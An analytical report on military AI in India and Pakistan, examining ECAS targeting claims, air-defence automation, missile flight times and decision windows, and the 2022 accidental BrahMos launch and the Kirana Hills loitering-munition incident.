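A commander who sees a radar marked as a single symbol on a map may not know how much of that information was measured and how much was inferred. Crossed bearings only narrow the radar's location to an area, and a comparison with old records gives only a probability that the identification is correct. The radar may also have moved after it was switched off.

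Pakistan can exploit this too. Ali (2026), a researcher at an air-power think tank in Islamabad, writes that Pakistan's air force spoofed Indian radars and used decoys in May 2025. A truck-mounted transmitter that copies a missile radar's signal could make an empty field convincingly appear to contain that radar, unless another sensor showed that only the truck was there.

### What does the 94 percent figure measure?

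Many newspapers printed the figure, but they were all reporting the same briefing, and their versions differ. Rediff quotes Sahni as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" in tracking Pakistani sensors. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* gives more than 94 percent for "locating and enabling targeting". The same newspaper headlined another report *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, but Sahni's quoted words are about finding targets, not hitting them. He said the system could pinpoint where a gun or missile unit "would be located on the border", which sounds more like a prediction than a sighting.

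Even if the figure measures how well the software finds things, it could be the share of marks on the screen that were correct, the share of all Pakistani equipment that the software found, or the share of signals that it matched to the right type of radar. These shares can differ greatly. Suppose the software examines 1,000 places, 50 of which contain a gun, and judges 94 percent of both the occupied and the empty places correctly. It finds 47 of the 50 guns, but it also marks 57 of the 950 empty places. Fewer than half of its marks are right, although the army could truthfully call the software 94 percent accurate.

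The army also has not explained how it checked the software's estimates. Its officers could not count the guns at Pakistani positions in person. They may have compared the estimates with drone or satellite pictures, which would be a fair test if the pictures covered the software's wrong estimates as well as its right ones. They may instead have tested the software on old records kept out of its training, which would show how well it predicted Pakistani habits in peacetime. An army under fire moves more often and switches off its transmitters, so the Pakistani army's behaviour in May 2025 may have been quite different from those records.

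The records are probably valuable. Twenty-six years of them would reach back to about 1999, when Indian intelligence failed to notice the extra Pakistani battalions opposite Kargil. A system that tracks which unit owns which radio could help catch such a change. But long records help most with old equipment, and Pakistan has been buying new Chinese radars and missiles. Pakistan can also change its habits now that India has announced how closely it tracks them.

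Satellite images of the damage in Pakistan do not help check the claim either, because India's best-documented strikes hit runways, hangars and the headquarters of militant groups, sites whose positions it could have known for years. Sahni was talking about mobile equipment near the border, where the two armies fought mainly with artillery, and there is no independent count of what the Indian guns hit. It is believable that ECAS recognises familiar Pakistani transmitters well, but nobody outside the army can check whether 94 of every 100 marks on an Indian screen were real targets.

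The number of applications is easier to accept but less informative. The 23 programs covered operations, intelligence and logistics, and the army has named only a few. ANI's report describes all 23 as using AI models, but the government's description of Sanjay, whose picture fed into the effort, does not mention AI. Sahni also said that humans remained involved in decisions throughout, but he did not say how long they had to check a target or how often they rejected one.

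### India's air-defence networks

The Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS) is the Indian air force's main air-defence network. It combines data from ground radars, radar aircraft, naval radars and civilian air traffic control. Akashteer does a similar job for the Indian army at low altitude. Its vehicles give radar crews, control rooms and gunners the same picture, and help them assign weapons to approaching aircraft, drones and missiles.

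A shared picture should reduce accidents like the one at Budgam in 2019, when air traffic controllers knew a helicopter was Indian but the missile crew did not. PIB's *Akashteer*, a release from the Indian government's press office, makes this argument and credits the system with stopping "every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May. That is hard to reconcile with India's admission of limited damage at four air bases, unless falling debris caused all of it.

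The release calls Akashteer automated but never says that it uses AI, though other accounts do. *India's Multi-layered Air Defence Network* (2025), from the Indian defence magazine Defstrat, describes "AI-based fusion algorithms" and repeats the claim of a perfect record. An article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine connected to the Stimson Center, calls Akashteer "fully AI powered". The Indian government's account of 14 May 2025, four days after the ceasefire, mentions AI only as the future of autonomous drones. Akashteer may contain some machine learning, but the public evidence shows an automated network that was still growing, with just over 100 of 455 planned units in early 2025, according to Defstrat.

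The government release refers to "automated, real-time engagement decisions", which could mean that the software recommends a weapon and an officer approves the shot, or that the software fires unless an officer stops it. The release does not explain which one India uses. A program with fixed rules could work either way, so the level of automation does not show whether the system uses AI.

### The army's unfinished language model

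Sahni also announced a large language model for the army, which he expected to be fully functional within six months, by about April 2026, after testing and validation. The Defense Post's *India to Embed AI Tech Into Army Systems Under New Roadmap* summarises an earlier army plan that gave language models mostly clerical work, such as condensing long reports, turning speech into text and running chatbots. The plan also included pattern and threat detection, where a mistake would matter much more.

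There is no public sign that the model had entered service by late November 2026. On 27 October 2026 the private Indian AI company Sarvam announced a broader project, an agreement with the defence ministry's joint staff to develop AI for the army, navy and air force. The agreement runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) lists decision support, target acquisition and data fusion among the agreement's main purposes, with humans overseeing operational decisions. Sarvam will run its own models, including Sarvam 105B, on computers in India.

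This memorandum of understanding records what the two sides intend to build, not what Sarvam has delivered. It is unclear whether Sarvam's models will replace the army's own model, run alongside it or help to finish it. All three services will have access to the same models, which IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) presents as a way for one service to learn from another's projects. Sharing models could also spread a fault across the services. If the army and the air force ask the same model about the same radar, matching answers do not independently confirm each other.

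The plan moves language models closer to choosing targets and advising commanders, so the models' behaviour in simulated crises is more relevant to India than when they were mainly used to summarise reports. India's military leaders want the speed AI offers. General Raja Subramani, who succeeded Anil Chauhan as chief of defence staff, predicted "a decisive advantage" for any military that can harness AI and act on it quickly, according to IANS's *CDS General Raja Subramani unveils India's blueprint for future warfare* (2026).

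### Pakistan's AI centre

Pakistan's air force opened its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in August 2020. The air force's chief at the time said the centre would bring AI into air operations and help develop sensor fusion, according to Profit's *PAF establishes center for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The defence news site Quwa (2020) noted at the time that the scope of the centre's work was not public.

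*CENTAIC's Transformation Under PAF NASTP* (2024), an article in *Second to None*, a magazine about the air force, describes two of the centre's directorates. One works on air operations and on reducing the mental workload of the people who run them. The other develops software to recognise objects in satellite images and transcribe speech. In 2021 the air force moved the centre into its new technology park, because it had too few trained specialists and could not pay experienced AI developers from its own budget. The centre also discussed a joint laboratory with Turkey's aerospace industry. The laboratory would use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to help aircraft operate without a pilot.

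The magazine is promotional, but it credits CENTAIC with prototypes, not systems in daily use. South Asian Voices says the centre also works on automated threat recognition and "cognitive" electronic warfare, meaning jamming that adapts to the signals it detects. No public evidence connects this work to a particular action in May 2025. CENTAIC may still have contributed without public acknowledgement, since image recognition and speech transcription would be useful to an air force that photographs Indian bases and listens to Indian pilots.

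### The kill chain of 7 May

Pakistani officers usually explain the air battle of 7 May 2025 in terms of their "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The most detailed report is the Reuters article *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), which draws on anonymous interviews with eight Pakistani and two Indian officials.

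Two of the Pakistani officials said a Pakistani-made system called Data Link 17 had connected Chinese equipment to a Swedish-made surveillance plane. The plane stayed well back and sent its radar picture to the J-10C fighters, which would explain how they could attack with their own radars off. Pakistani officials said the shot that hit a Rafale was fired from about 200 kilometres away, and Indian officials thought the distance was longer. The Indian pilots had believed they were safe beyond about 150 kilometres, the range usually given for the export version of the PL-15 missile.

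Michael Dahm, an American specialist on the Chinese military, gave a similar reconstruction in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle*, but thought a ground radar may have detected the Indian aircraft first. He drew on a Chinese defence magazine and said few details were available. Ali's later account from Islamabad relies on Dahm for this sequence, so it adds little independent support.

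None of these accounts mentions AI, and the sequence does not need it, because fixed calculations are enough for a radar plane to send a target's position to a fighter and for a missile to accept a new course. When Pakistan's air chief praised his "home-grown" kill chain in February 2026, he listed drones, electronic warfare, space and cyber capabilities, but not AI, according to ARY News' *PAF establishes unique home-grown multi-domain 'Kill Chain'* (2026). AI could still have been somewhere in the system, most plausibly in the electronic attack that Pakistan says it made on Indian sensors. Indian officials told Shah and Patel that the attack seemed to have disrupted their Sukhoi fighters but had not blinded the Rafales.

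The battle is therefore better evidence of what a good network can do than of what AI can do. Such a network is harder for India to build because its aircraft come from France, Russia and elsewhere and were not designed to share data. Indian officials told Reuters they were working on a similar network.

### How much did China provide?

China's supply of equipment to Pakistan is well documented. Pervaiz's *China’s Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* points to Chinese radars, drones and air defences as well as the J-10s and their missiles. He thinks the fighting showed that these could work as one network, though the HQ-9 air-defence missiles had weaknesses. But the network also included a Swedish surveillance plane, and Pakistan says it developed the data link itself.

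India and Pakistan disagree about whether China also supplied data during the fighting. India's deputy army chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, said that Pakistan had received "live inputs" from China, which implied radar and satellite data. He offered no evidence, and Pakistan denied the claim. China's foreign ministry said its military cooperation with Pakistan was normal and not aimed at any other country. Sahni also said in October that China had given Pakistan open and covert support. South Asian Voices found no sign that CENTAIC shared operational systems or real-time data links with China.

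Some of these statements are compatible. China could have given Pakistan satellite images before the fighting, or helped its crews with Chinese equipment, without sending targets to Pakistani fighters during the battle. Shah and Patel report that China's air chief visited Pakistan in July 2025 to learn how its air force had put the kill chain together. If so, Chinese commanders did not already know every detail, which is slight evidence against the claim that they ran it. The visit does not rule out that China supplied satellite data.

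The uncertainty could matter in another crisis even if Singh was wrong. Indian commanders who believe that China is watching their aircraft for Pakistan may overestimate how much Pakistan knows and how fast it can react.

### AI in nuclear command

No public evidence shows that India's Strategic Forces Command or Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division uses AI to assess a nuclear attack, recommend a response or transmit an order. According to South Asian Voices, Pakistan has called for meaningful human control over military AI in United Nations debates, while India has supported principles such as safety and accountability. Both positions concern military AI in general and do not show what software either nuclear command has installed.

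Nuclear command is also less separate from other military systems than its organisation suggests. If missiles were flying towards Delhi, India's leaders would probably learn of them partly through the same air-defence network that tracks drones. ECAS, which the army built for artillery battles, looks for missile units. Some Pakistani missile units have nuclear roles, so ECAS might also help to track nuclear launchers. AI could therefore affect the information that nuclear decision-makers receive even if their own command centres do not use it.

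Both governments keep even the number of their warheads secret. They would probably say nothing about AI in their nuclear commands whether they had adopted it or rejected it, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

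## How much time do leaders have, and which part of it can AI change?

How long leaders have to make a nuclear decision depends on what they are deciding. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* puts it at minutes if a country plans to launch on warning, firing its own missiles before the enemy's land, and at days or weeks in some other situations. India and Pakistan face both kinds of deadline: the time between a provocation, such as a militant attack, and the military responses that follow, and the time between a missile's launch and its impact. AI could affect both, but writers often use evidence about one to make claims about the other.

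### From provocation to response

Many analysts think that crises between India and Pakistan now develop faster than they used to. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia*, an essay in a defence journal, argues that crises which once took days or weeks now develop within hours, and that leaders have far less time for early deliberation. Anil Chauhan, speaking as India's chief of defence staff, said of the May 2025 conflict that "decisions are compressed in time", according to Asianet Newsable's *India must be ready for short, intense wars*.

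| Crisis | Provocation | Wait before India's first strike | Gap before Pakistan's reply | Length after the first strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Intruders sighted, 3 May | 22 days, until the cabinet approved air strikes | None; Pakistani troops were already fighting | About two months |
| 2001–02 | Attack on parliament, 13 December | No strike | No reply | No war; ten months of mobilisation |
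| 2016 | Attack at Uri, 18 September | 11 days | No reply; Pakistan denied the raid | Hours |
| 2019 | Pulwama bombing, 14 February | 12 days | About 30 hours | Three days, until the pilot went home |
| 2025 | Pahalgam attack, 22 April | 15 days | Same night in the air; about a day for the drones India reported | Just under four days |

India waited 11, 12 and 15 days before striking in the last three crises. The wait did not get shorter over these crises, though three cases are too few to establish a trend. The Cuban missile crisis, which Lewis uses as an example of a crisis in which leaders had time, lasted 13 days.

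India spent most of the 22 days in 1999 working out what it was facing. Once it understood, the cabinet approved air strikes within about a day, the fastest political decision in the table.

In 2025, Modi left the timing to his commanders for the last eight days of India's wait before striking, which was about half of it. Better planning software might have shortened that stage, but it would have had less effect on the diplomacy and political bargaining around it. The Indian army was already using AI to find targets, but India still waited longer than in 2016 or 2019.

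The claim that leaders' time is shrinking fits the exchanges after the first strike much better. Pakistan's first reply took about 30 hours in 2019, but in 2025 it came during India's opening attack. By the last night of that conflict, the two sides' missile attacks almost coincided. *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy* (Tarapore 2026) describes these exchanges as spreading to more and more military targets.

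The essay on crisis management reaches its more sweeping conclusion partly because it measures time from different starting points. It counts 48 hours for the 2019 crisis, starting from India's air strike and leaving out the 12 days between the bombing and the strike. It also dates Pakistan's reply to the day of the strike, but Pakistan replied the next day. For 2025, its comparison of the crises lists the hours between military actions alongside the seconds available to assess an incoming missile.

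Exchanges can become faster without AI. In 2001 India's strike corps took about three weeks to reach the border, while aircraft and missiles can attack within hours of an order. The long wait before the first strike probably also speeds up the exchange that follows, because the other side can use the time to put its forces on alert and choose its targets.

Diplomats therefore have most of their time before the first strike. In both 2019 and 2025, American officials made their most urgent telephone calls after India had attacked, when only a few days of fighting remained.

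### From launch to impact

A short calculation gives a rough flight time for a ballistic missile, which burns its fuel in the first minute or two and then coasts like a thrown ball. Suppose the ground is flat, air resistance is negligible, and the missile begins coasting at speed v and an angle of 45 degrees, which carries it farthest.

- Its range is R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared.
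- Its time in flight is t = √2 × v/g.
- Since v = √(gR), the time is **t = √(2R/g)**.

For 300 kilometres, the range of India's Prithvi-II missile, this gives 247 seconds, or about four minutes. For 700 kilometres, the range of its Agni-I, it gives 378 seconds, or just over six minutes. Both ranges come from NTI's *India Missile Overview*.

In *Early Warning in South Asia*, the physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) used an equivalent formula for the 581 kilometres between Pakistan's Sargodha air base and New Delhi. They calculated that a missile would coast for 347 seconds, then added a minute for the powered start and another for atmospheric re-entry, for a total of about eight minutes. Lewis gives about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and under six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad.

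An attacker can shorten the flight time by using a missile with more range than it needs and firing it on a low path, known as a depressed trajectory. In one of the physicists' simulations, a missile with a maximum range of about 1,080 kilometres travelled 611 kilometres in 312 seconds. It climbed to only 54 kilometres, compared with 250 on its maximum-range path.

CISS, a Pakistani think tank, puts the flight time between the two countries at less than three minutes. A missile on an ordinary path covers only about 160 kilometres in that time, according to the formula. The claim could be true for Lahore, which is close to the border, but not for New Delhi, which is much too far away.

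Cruise missiles fly through the air under power, so their flight time is simply distance divided by speed. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives India's BrahMos a speed of Mach 2.8 to 3.5, or roughly three times the speed of sound, and Pakistan's subsonic cruise missiles about Mach 0.8. Taking the speed of sound near the ground as 340 metres per second gives these times:

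| Distance | Ballistic missile, coasting only | BrahMos at Mach 2.8 | Subsonic cruise missile at Mach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 700 km | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 43 minutes |

The same article quotes two to five minutes for the BrahMos and ten to fifteen for Pakistan's missiles. Those times fit attacks near the border better than attacks deep inside either country.

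Even a slow missile can give little warning if it flies low, because ground radar cannot detect anything below the horizon. A radar 20 metres above flat ground would first detect a missile flying at a height of 50 metres when it was about 48 kilometres away. A subsonic missile covers that distance in about three minutes and a BrahMos in about 50 seconds. Radar aircraft can detect low-flying missiles from much farther away, if one is in the right place.

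This makes a Pakistani claim about May 2025 more believable. In an interview that July, the Pakistani official Rana Sanaullah spoke of the danger that Pakistan might have mistaken a BrahMos for a nuclear missile. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* reports that, according to Pakistani officials, the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge which warhead the missiles carried. Pakistan has an interest in making India's attack look reckless, but the timing is physically plausible for a low-flying missile. More time might not have helped the military identify the warhead, because radar can measure a missile's path and speed but cannot detect which warhead it carries. Pakistan's leaders could also wait to see what exploded before choosing a nuclear response, so they did not have to decide within those seconds.

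### What is left for a decision

The time for deliberation is what remains of the flight after everyone else has done their work:

**Decision time = launch to impact − (detection + assessment + communication + execution)**

Detection ends when a sensor first picks up the missile. Assessment means working out whether the signal is real and where the missile is going. Communication means reaching the leaders, and execution means sending their order and carrying it out. Execution time counts toward the total only if leaders want to act before the missile lands.

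Mian and his colleagues calculated how quickly an Israeli-made Green Pine radar, a type India had bought, could detect and track a missile if placed at Ambala in northern India. It would detect a missile flying low from Sargodha to New Delhi about 87 seconds after launch, then need some 20 seconds of tracking to establish that the missile was heading for India. That would leave roughly 200 seconds for everything else.

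Two hundred seconds is very little by American standards. In the Cold War procedure that the physicists describe, officers at the warning command had three minutes just to judge how far to trust a signal, and the president had about ten to decide. But Scientific American reports that American staff once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet attack was false, which is longer than an ordinary missile flight from Sargodha to New Delhi.

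Satellites that detect the heat of a launch would give leaders only slightly more time. Mian and colleagues calculate that a satellite would gain 30 to 60 seconds over radar, because it can't detect a missile until the missile rises above the clouds. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, satellites gained several minutes. In The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026), the head of Digantara, an Indian space-surveillance company, says that detection from space gives leaders a clear window to assess an attack and respond, but he has a commercial interest in the technology.

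AI could speed up assessment, for instance by comparing a radar track with satellite data and records of earlier missile tests. It cannot slow the missile or make it rise above the horizon sooner. In the example below, the detection and flight times are based on the physicists' estimates, and the other figures are only illustrative.

| Seconds | Ordinary path, no AI | Ordinary path, AI halves assessment | Low path, AI halves assessment |
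|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | 480 | 480 | 300 |
| Detection | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Assessment | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Communication | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Execution | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| **Left for the decision** | **90** | **150** | **−30** |

On the ordinary path, AI adds a minute to the minute and a half leaders have, which is a large improvement. But the attacker can take away three minutes by choosing the low path, and then no order could take effect before impact. *When early warning is no warning* (2004), the physicists' newspaper article, concluded that leaders could only trigger a plan made in advance. It argued that warning systems would add to the danger and urged both countries to give them up.

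The two minutes for execution are also optimistic. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their launchers, so it could not fire within minutes of a surprise attack. India has moved towards faster launches. The head of its defence research agency promised missiles in sealed canisters that could launch in "just a few minutes", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *India’s Missile Modernization Beyond Minimum Deterrence*. The calculation therefore matters most in a crisis, after one or both countries have put their missiles on alert.

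Leaders can avoid the deadline by deciding in advance to absorb an attack and respond afterwards, which gives them hours to find out what hit them. India's policy of no first use assumes that India can do this. But leaders will wait only if they trust that enough weapons, and somebody with the authority to use them, will survive, and an extra minute of warning does little to increase that trust.

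### Who gets the time that AI saves?

The same equation applies to the hours between conventional strikes, except that the deadline is the enemy's next attack or the government's own promise to respond, rather than a missile's flight time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country that has just been attacked expects another wave in 24 hours.

| Hours | No AI | Defender uses AI | Attacker also plans faster | Defender promises to reply within 12 hours |
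|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the deadline | 24 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Detection and assessment | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Communication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Execution | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Left for the decision** | **10** | **13** | **7** | **1** |

At first, AI gives the defending leaders three more hours. If the attacker uses similar software to prepare its second wave in 18 hours, the defending leaders have less time than they had without AI. A promise to reply within 12 hours leaves them one hour, even if the attacker is no faster. Leaders gain time only if AI saves them more hours than they lose to an earlier deadline.

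Military leaders in both countries publicly emphasise fast responses. On 1 May 2025, while Pakistan was expecting an Indian strike, General Munir promised a swift and "notch-up" response, according to Asia News Network's *Any military misadventure by India* (2025). That October, his commanders spoke of a "new normal" of swift retaliation, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan army’s top brass warns India*. In The News International's *CDF Munir warns India of 'even more swift response next time'* (2025), Munir says the next response will be even faster. India's new defence chief, Raja Subramani, said in September 2026 that his forces were fully prepared to respond quickly to any Pakistani threat, according to Jagran's Hindi-language report *'पाकिस्तान को सबक सिखाएंगे', CDS बोले* (2026).

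These threats are meant to deter rather than to set a timetable. Pakistan did not launch its main announced operation until three days after India's first strike in 2025, despite Munir's promise. But a government that has promised speed in public will find it harder to explain a pause.

In APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, the analyst Sahar Khan argues that AI used well outside nuclear launch systems is already reducing the time for decisions. Automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting speed up conventional fighting, so a commander may have only seconds to check a threat, and the fighting could escalate faster than political leaders can respond. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. Military competition is another reason to expect this. South Asian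 Voices quotes an Indian air marshal, Ashutosh Dixit, who said in June 2025 that whoever observes, orients, decides and acts fastest would win future wars.

The South Asian Voices article exaggerates when it says that AI-enabled systems almost entirely bypass verification and political deliberation. India's leaders spent 15 days choosing a response to the Pahalgam attack, and there is no public evidence that software made any of the major decisions in the four days that followed. Khan's narrower claim, about commanders responding to aircraft and drones, is more convincing because automation is already common in those responses.

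In contrast, Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that using AI for early warning could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, because a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and take in more of the data that modern sensors produce. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that AI should create time, but warns that states may rush to automate their responses instead. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also says that AI improves strategic warning, but that it speeds up decisions and adds new uncertainties.

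Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that leaders would get the extra time at all. A model that is highly accurate in tests can still make rare errors, including ones no human would make, and people may be unable to see why it reached its conclusion. With nuclear war at stake, somebody has to check the answer. If that takes a minute in the missile example above, it uses up the minute that AI saved. Their objection is weaker where a second sensor can confirm the warning quickly without relying on the same model.

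Amoroso and his colleagues also distinguish between an inherent shortage of time, as when a missile is in flight, and an induced one, which an organisation creates by making people keep pace with a machine. Their example of an induced shortage comes from the war in Gaza. Israeli magazines, citing unnamed military sources, reported that AI had raised the number of proposed targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The pressure on the officers checking targets came from the number of targets and from superiors who wanted more approvals, not from an incoming missile.

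Governments in South Asia can do most about the induced shortage of time. Participants in a workshop reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) worried more about AI built for rapid decisions than about AI whose results people could check without time pressure. The two weeks or so before an Indian strike leave time for such checks. Analysts could use AI to search intercepted messages for the organisers of an attack, then check its conclusions before ministers acted on them. But the same software could finish a target list in two days instead of eight, which would give a prime minister under pressure to retaliate one less reason to wait.

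## Could automated warning turn an accident or false alarm into escalation?

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan's air defence officers had less than seven minutes to work out whether they were under attack. The missile, almost certainly a BrahMos cruise missile, crashed near the town of Mian Channu without hurting anyone. Neither government has suggested that AI played any part, but an automated warning system would make, or help make, the kind of assessment those officers faced.

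### Seven minutes on 9 March 2022

Pakistan's military described the flight at a briefing the next day (Dawn, 2022). The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) gives the times to the second.

| Pakistan time | What Pakistan's air force reported |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Radar detects a fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, at 40,000 feet |
| About a minute and a half later | After flying southwest for 70–80 km, the object turns northwest towards Pakistan |
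| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan |

The time of the turn is an estimate based on the missile's reported speed of Mach 2.5 to 3. Before the turn, the missile was not heading for Pakistan, and Pakistani officers thought it was probably going to an Indian firing range. After the turn, they had about five minutes before it hit the ground.

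Indian officials dispute this track and said the missile took off near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it. The Federation of American Scientists considers this more likely, because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If the missile did take off near Ambala, it had been flying for more than three minutes before Pakistani radar detected it.

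ThePrint's *Missile accidentally fired ‘during inspection’ at secret IAF base, Pakistan ‘didn’t track’* cites Indian security officials who say that Pakistan published the wrong path and could not track the missile at all. Pakistan's figures are inconsistent, since covering 124 kilometres in three minutes and 44 seconds means an average of about 550 metres per second, while Mach 2.5 at that height is about 740. The missile may have slowed as it came down, or one of the figures may be wrong. But an Indian news channel reported a tremendous explosion in the border city of Sri Ganganagar at roughly the time the missile would have passed it on the Pakistani track. Pakistan probably detected the missile late but did follow some of its flight.

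People on the ground were also confused. According to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022), Dawn initially reported that a private aircraft had crashed and that its only occupant was safe.

### Why Pakistan did not fire back

Pakistan's military said it had not tried to shoot the missile down because its peacetime procedures differ from those for war or escalation. Its next steps are less certain. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said that Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile at India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Clary's *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, in War on the Rocks, refers to reports that Pakistan considered retaliating until it examined the crash site and found no meaningful damage. No Pakistani official has confirmed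 either version.

As a precaution, Pakistan's air force stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert, according to an Indian newspaper that the Federation of American Scientists cites. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March. Pakistani officials would say only that they had taken "whatever tactical actions had to be taken".

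*SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (South Asian Voices, 2022), an interview with a specialist on South Asian nuclear forces, lists several clues that pointed to an accident. India had fired only one missile, its forces were not moving, and Pakistan would have intercepted no unusual military communications. O'Donnell thinks Pakistan may also have been watching the launch site closely enough to see that nobody had fitted a warhead, but that would require Pakistan to have identified the site correctly, which it probably had not.

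Pakistan also had no need to decide before the missile landed. One cruise missile could not destroy its nuclear forces, so its commanders lost little by waiting to see what it hit. They waited even though Pakistan believes some BrahMos missiles may be nuclear-armed, according to O'Donnell. The Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that BrahMos missiles can carry nuclear warheads. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* recounts that Pakistan's military later called the missile "certainly unarmed" and did not accuse India of firing it deliberately.

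### India's silence and the inquiry

Bloomberg's sources said India did not use the army hotline to tell Pakistan about the launch. Indian air force officials were instead shutting down their missile systems to prevent more launches. Under a 1991 agreement, each country must promptly investigate any accidental violation of the other's airspace and report the results to the other's air force "without delay".

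India made its first public statement on 11 March, two days after the launch. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). ThePrint's sources said India had told Pakistan privately well before the Pakistani briefing on 10 March, but refused to say when or at what level. Pakistan says India admitted nothing until after that briefing. A US congressional staffer told The Caravan that officials at the Indian embassy in Washington had dismissed Pakistan's claim as a fabrication, which is hard to reconcile with an early private admission.

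India may not have known at first where its missile had gone. Its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, but did not say how much later. Clary also considers the possibility that India hoped Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris.

On 12 March Pakistan rejected India's "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022)). India went ahead with its own inquiry, which attributed the launch to human error. On 23 August the Indian air force announced that it had dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* (2022)). India had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation to a fault in the missile,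 because it had agreed in January to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for $375 million.

More details emerged when one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. According to the air force's reply, summarised in The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, a convoy was about to move as part of an inspection, and its commander had failed to ensure that the crews disconnected the "combat connectors" between the missiles and a junction box on the launcher. The crew knew the missiles were still connected but did not stop the launcher's commander from committing the "unsafe act" of launching. Sharma says that two other officers ignored on-screen warnings, including a bright red one about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force denies his allegations against the more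 senior of them.

The Pakistani researcher Atia Ali Kazmi complains that India released "selectively curated information" about the crew. The air force did avoid a court martial partly to keep secret matters out of public view. It is also unclear whether the missile carried a warhead. ThePrint's sources described a practice missile without one, but the air force's court filing calls it a combat missile. Bloomberg's sources said that it "didn't arm itself" because it never reached its intended destination, which suggests that it had a warhead to arm.

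A government lawyer told the same court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissals, which gave him reason to stress the danger, but Clary had made a similar point days after the accident, asking what would have happened if the missile had taken off during the 2019 crisis, when India was reportedly threatening Pakistan with a missile attack.

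### A stray munition in the Kirana Hills

India may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by mistake during the May 2025 conflict. The hills, which have links to Pakistan's nuclear programme, are about ten kilometres from the Sargodha air base. In August 2026, Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha before it struck the base (Telangana Today, *Loitering munition may have hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor*, 2026). He said one of them found no radar, stayed in the air until its time ran out and "must have come and hit one of those hills".

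Chauhan did not name the weapon. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) calls it "likely" a Harop. The Harop's predecessor, the Harpy, grew partly out of a cancelled German project of the 1980s, according to Vayu Aerospace's *The Loitering Munitions of South Asia* (2026). A munition of this kind finds its target by listening:

1. Before launch, the crew loads a search area and a list of radar signals, each with its frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them.
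2. The munition circles the area with its receiver on. It sends out no radar beam of its own.
3. When it picks up a signal, its software compares the signal with the list. If several radars match, it picks the one to which the crew gave the highest priority.
4. It turns towards the signal and dives, keeping the source straight ahead.
5. If the radar switches off, the munition loses its guide. It may climb and resume the search if it has enough fuel.

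The Harpy does all this without further orders. The Harop also has a camera and a radio link, so an operator can choose a target or call off an attack. Neither weapon needs AI to compare a radar pulse with a list. A learned model might recognise a radar that was not on the list, but it could also mistake a harmless transmitter for a military one.

Designers can program a munition to destroy itself, return for landing or crash in a chosen empty area if it finds no target. Chauhan described a cruder weapon that, after about two hours, "will come and hit somewhere". A commander who sends such a weapon to search near a nuclear site therefore accepts some chance of hitting the site, even if he has left it off the target list.

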